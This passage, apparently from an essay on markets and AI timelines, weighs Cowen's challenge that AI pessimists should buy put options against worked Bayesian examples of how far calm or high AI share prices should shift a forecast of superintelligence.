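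The gains in AI shares since Baumann wrote raise the same issue. Nvidia's shares rose mostly because its sales did, so investors in 2018 can't have expected anything like the sales that followed. According to the efficient market hypothesis, nobody could have foreseen this from public information. Yet some people who took short timelines seriously acted on that information. The commenter who doubted that believers had enough money said he had invested in AI shares, and that such bets had earned well above market returns since the 2010s. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, recalls that people worried about AI safety gave him tips such as "buy Nvidia", which paid off well.

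It is hard to know how much credit they deserve, because nobody kept a list of every tip. Someone who had followed Baumann's example and bought Alphabet would have done only slightly better than the Nasdaq-100 by November 2026. But a forecaster who expected an AI boom should gain some credibility now that one has happened. Suppose that in 2018 believers in fast progress gave a boom of this size a 30% chance, while a typical investor gave it 5%. The boom then multiplies the odds that the believers had the better picture of AI by six. If those odds had been one to four, they become three to two.

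That is a reason to give less weight to the 2018 prices, but it doesn't show that H was right. The ten years from Baumann's post don't end until July 2028, and H could have been right even if superintelligence hasn't arrived by then.

Investors and Aschenbrenner now disagree about Anthropic's revenue in 2027, which they will be able to check much sooner, by early 2028. IBTimes UK reports that his fund expects Anthropic's annualised revenue to reach between $420 billion and $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, depending on how severely its growth is constrained. Analysts expected revenue of about $130 billion for the whole of 2027. Annualised revenue at the end of a year of fast growth is higher than the year's total, but this explains only a small part of the gap.

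### Cowen's challenge

A bet on superintelligence may also pay out when money no longer matters. In an argument from the Effective Altruism Forum, an asset pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. By then its last owner is either dead or so rich that $100 is no use to her. She therefore won't pay anything for the asset the day before, so nobody will buy it earlier to sell to her, and its price is always zero, even if everyone knows that transformative AI is coming.

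AI shares differ from this asset because developers can earn money before superintelligence arrives. Buyers can also expect property to still matter afterwards in some futures, and investors with short timelines evidently do buy the shares. The argument works better against a company whose staff expect the changes to be both very near and total. On the day of Anthropic's listing, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge argued that Anthropic is such a company. It said Anthropic's employees expect either catastrophe or such abundance that money loses its importance, so people who buy the shares hoping to get rich are betting against what its staff believe.

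The economist Tyler Cowen thinks AI pessimists give up too easily on trading on their beliefs. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he asks why people who expect AI to kill everyone don't bet on share prices falling. Many answered that the end would come as a complete surprise. Cowen replied that this amounted to predicting that no future evidence would persuade any more investors, and he took that as a sign of a weak argument.

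Cowen made the challenge more specific in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026). A put option gives its owner the right to sell an investment at a fixed price. If that price is far below today's, the option is cheap and pays only after a large fall. Cowen suggested that worried people spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such options and keep the rest of their money in shares. He argued that most bad scenarios would include a period of visible trouble in which they could cash in before anyone died.

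The value of this advice depends on how pessimistic the buyer is. Suppose the options pay 20 times their cost in a crash, and ordinary crashes have a 5% chance each year, so the price is fair. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, with market panic beforehand in half of those cases, adds about half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a crash. On average, she gets back $1.10 for each dollar, but she loses the whole dollar in about 19 years out of 20. If she sees a 50% chance of extinction, she gets back about $1.67 on average. Cowen's question is therefore fair to ask of the most pessimistic people, but others can sincerely believe what they claim and still not buy the options.

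The Economist responded in September 2026 with a column that appears in Hindustan Times as *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*. It accepts that investors can trade on the milder dangers. Fear of AI-assisted hacking, for example, had helped to more than double the share price of CrowdStrike, a cyber-security company, in six months, to nearly 200 times its expected earnings. Investors could also buy insurance against the default of regional banks, which may be easy targets for hackers. But insurers struggle to price newer threats because they have little data, and extinction is impossible to hedge because nobody would be left to pay the claim.

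Yglesias adds that people who worry about AI safety mostly expect AI to become extremely powerful, and that this belief matters more for their investments than the chance of extinction does. Some of them recommend options that pay if the stock market rises sharply. Cowen had ruled out evidence of this kind, because someone who buys shares for the wrong reason can still earn a normal return. Owning Nvidia shares is poor evidence of a belief in doom, as Cowen says, but Baumann's argument concerns timelines, and buying AI shares is the obvious trade for someone who expects short ones.

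Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* notes that Cowen's critics usually answer either that they bought Nvidia and got rich, or that markets cannot price something so unforeseeable. Both answers can be true if the first is about growing AI sales and the second is about extinction. Investors who believed both would push up AI shares, but market prices would not show that they feared extinction.

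Anyone who says that prices would stay calm whatever happened can deny that calm prices count against their view. But given Cowen's point about persuasion, they must also explain why the coming years of AI progress would change so few minds. By September 2026, The Economist was already describing a growing fear of dangerous AI among investors, so some of the pessimists' ideas had evidently spread.

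### How far calm prices should change a forecast

Bayes' rule can quantify these doubts by comparing how likely the evidence is if a claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. Here, the claim is that short timelines are right, meaning that the public evidence justifies at least a 10% chance of superintelligence within ten years. The evidence is that prices show no sign that investors take this chance seriously.

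Suppose a forecaster gives the claim a 30% probability before she looks at any prices. If it is false, she expects silent prices with a probability of 0.95, leaving 0.05 for a bubble or some other false alarm. With x for the probability of silence if short timelines are right, her new probability is

(0.30 × x) ÷ (0.30 × x + 0.70 × 0.95)

For x = 0.6, this is 0.18 ÷ 0.845, or 21%.

| Probability of silent prices if short timelines are right | New probability that they are right |
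|---|---|
| 0.95 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 27% |
| 0.6 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 2% |

Only the last row comes close to refuting short timelines, and it requires the forecaster to be 95% sure that prices would have reacted visibly. For that to happen, investors with enough money would have to notice the evidence, and their belief would have to move prices enough for an observer to see. If she is 97.5% sure of each, she reaches 95%. If she gives the first a two-in-three chance and the second a 60% chance, the chance of a visible reaction is only 40%, so x = 0.6.

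It is hard to justify being 97.5% sure of the second condition. H would have added between 3.5% and 36% to Alphabet's price in 2018, depending on how the threats to shareholders' profits are related, and ordinary company news can obscure even a 36% rise. The history of lithium, the First World War and the pandemic doesn't support that much confidence in the first condition either.

If the public evidence justified a 50% chance of superintelligence within ten years, it would have a larger effect on prices than a 10% chance would have, and more investors would probably notice, so x might be 0.2 or lower. If prices show no sign of superintelligence, a forecaster should therefore treat that as stronger evidence against a confident prediction that it is near than against a prediction that gives it only a 10% chance.

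### Whether low prices count for more than high ones

As of December 2026, AI shares are no longer cheap, so the question is also how to interpret high prices. Bouchard (2025) argued in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* that AI shares were very probably in a bubble, and hoped that its collapse would make effective altruists rethink their belief in imminent AGI. A commenter replied that market prices still seemed to imply at least a 10% chance of AGI. Another objected that high valuations do not require such a chance. AI that made most office workers much more productive could be worth a great deal without being able to do all human work.

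In a further reply in the thread, a commenter argued that low AI share prices would be strong evidence against imminent AGI, but high prices would be only weak evidence for it. The commenter compared this to chess. If computers could not play chess well, that would be strong evidence against imminent AGI, but the fact that they can is not strong evidence for it, since they have done so since the 1990s without AGI following.

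Under Bayes' rule, low prices are strong evidence against short timelines only if they would be very unlikely when short timelines are right. High prices are weak evidence for short timelines if they would also be fairly likely when short timelines are wrong. The table again starts from 30% and compares three sets of assumptions.

| | Chance of high prices if short timelines are right | Chance of high prices if they are wrong | Result after low prices | Result after high prices |
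|---|---|---|---|---|
| As with chess | 0.95 | 0.5 | 4% | 45% |
| Only belief in superintelligence usually raises prices | 0.4 | 0.05 | 21% | 77% |
| Ordinary AI sales often raise prices too | 0.7 | 0.5 | 20% | 38% |

The first row shows the asymmetry described in the thread. The second uses the same numbers as the calculation with x = 0.6 and reverses the asymmetry. If investors often overlook superintelligence but rarely pay high prices for any other reason, low prices are weak evidence and high prices are strong evidence. This may have been a reasonable view in 2018, when AI developers had few products to sell. But ordinary sales and possibly a bubble can now explain high prices, so the third row, where neither high nor low prices change the forecast much, fits late 2026 better.

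The comparison with chess works better for superintelligence that is only a year or two away. Unless AI improved very suddenly, it would already be doing many jobs by that point, and its developers would have large and growing sales, which would be hard to reconcile with share prices close to zero. But H allows up to ten years, and a developer that will build superintelligence in nine years may have little to sell today.

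If Bouchard's bubble bursts, the third row suggests how much forecasters should change their minds. Someone who went from 30% to 38% because prices were high would drop to about 20% if low prices replaced high ones as the evidence. That drop is noticeable, but much smaller than the collapse in confidence Bouchard hoped for. A fall in prices caused by interest rates or regulation, as part of the November 2026 fall was, should change the forecast less.

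### Counting the same doubts twice

These calculations assume that the forecaster's 30% does not already reflect what investors believe, but it often does. She may have started at 50% after studying the technology, then lowered her forecast to 30% because most experts and most of the public expect superintelligence much later. Investors read the same experts and belong to the same public. If she now goes down to 21% because prices show no sign of superintelligence arriving soon, she may be counting the same doubt twice.

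In the debate over *AGI and the EMH*, one commenter argued that a forecaster who already knew that few wealthy and influential people expected AGI soon should not change her mind at all on learning that the market didn't expect it either. Defenders of the essay answered that prices can reflect what a few well-informed traders know, even when most people disagree. Prices are new evidence to the extent that these traders have done work the forecaster hasn't already taken into account.

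To avoid double counting, she has to estimate how likely prices are to show no sign of short timelines, given that experts and the public are sceptical. Suppose their scepticism raises that probability to 0.85 if short timelines are right and 0.97 if they are wrong. Her forecast then falls from 30% to 27%, rather than 21%. If investors copy the experts, the two probabilities are equal and her forecast stays at 30%.

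The same mistake is possible with several kinds of market evidence. Baumann cited both share prices and the lack of discussion in stock market news, and someone could add bond yields from the years when they were low. If all three were independent, and each were as strong as share prices that show no sign of short timelines with x = 0.6, they would reduce a 30% probability to about 10%. But they largely reflect the beliefs of the same investors, who may all have overlooked superintelligence for the same reason.
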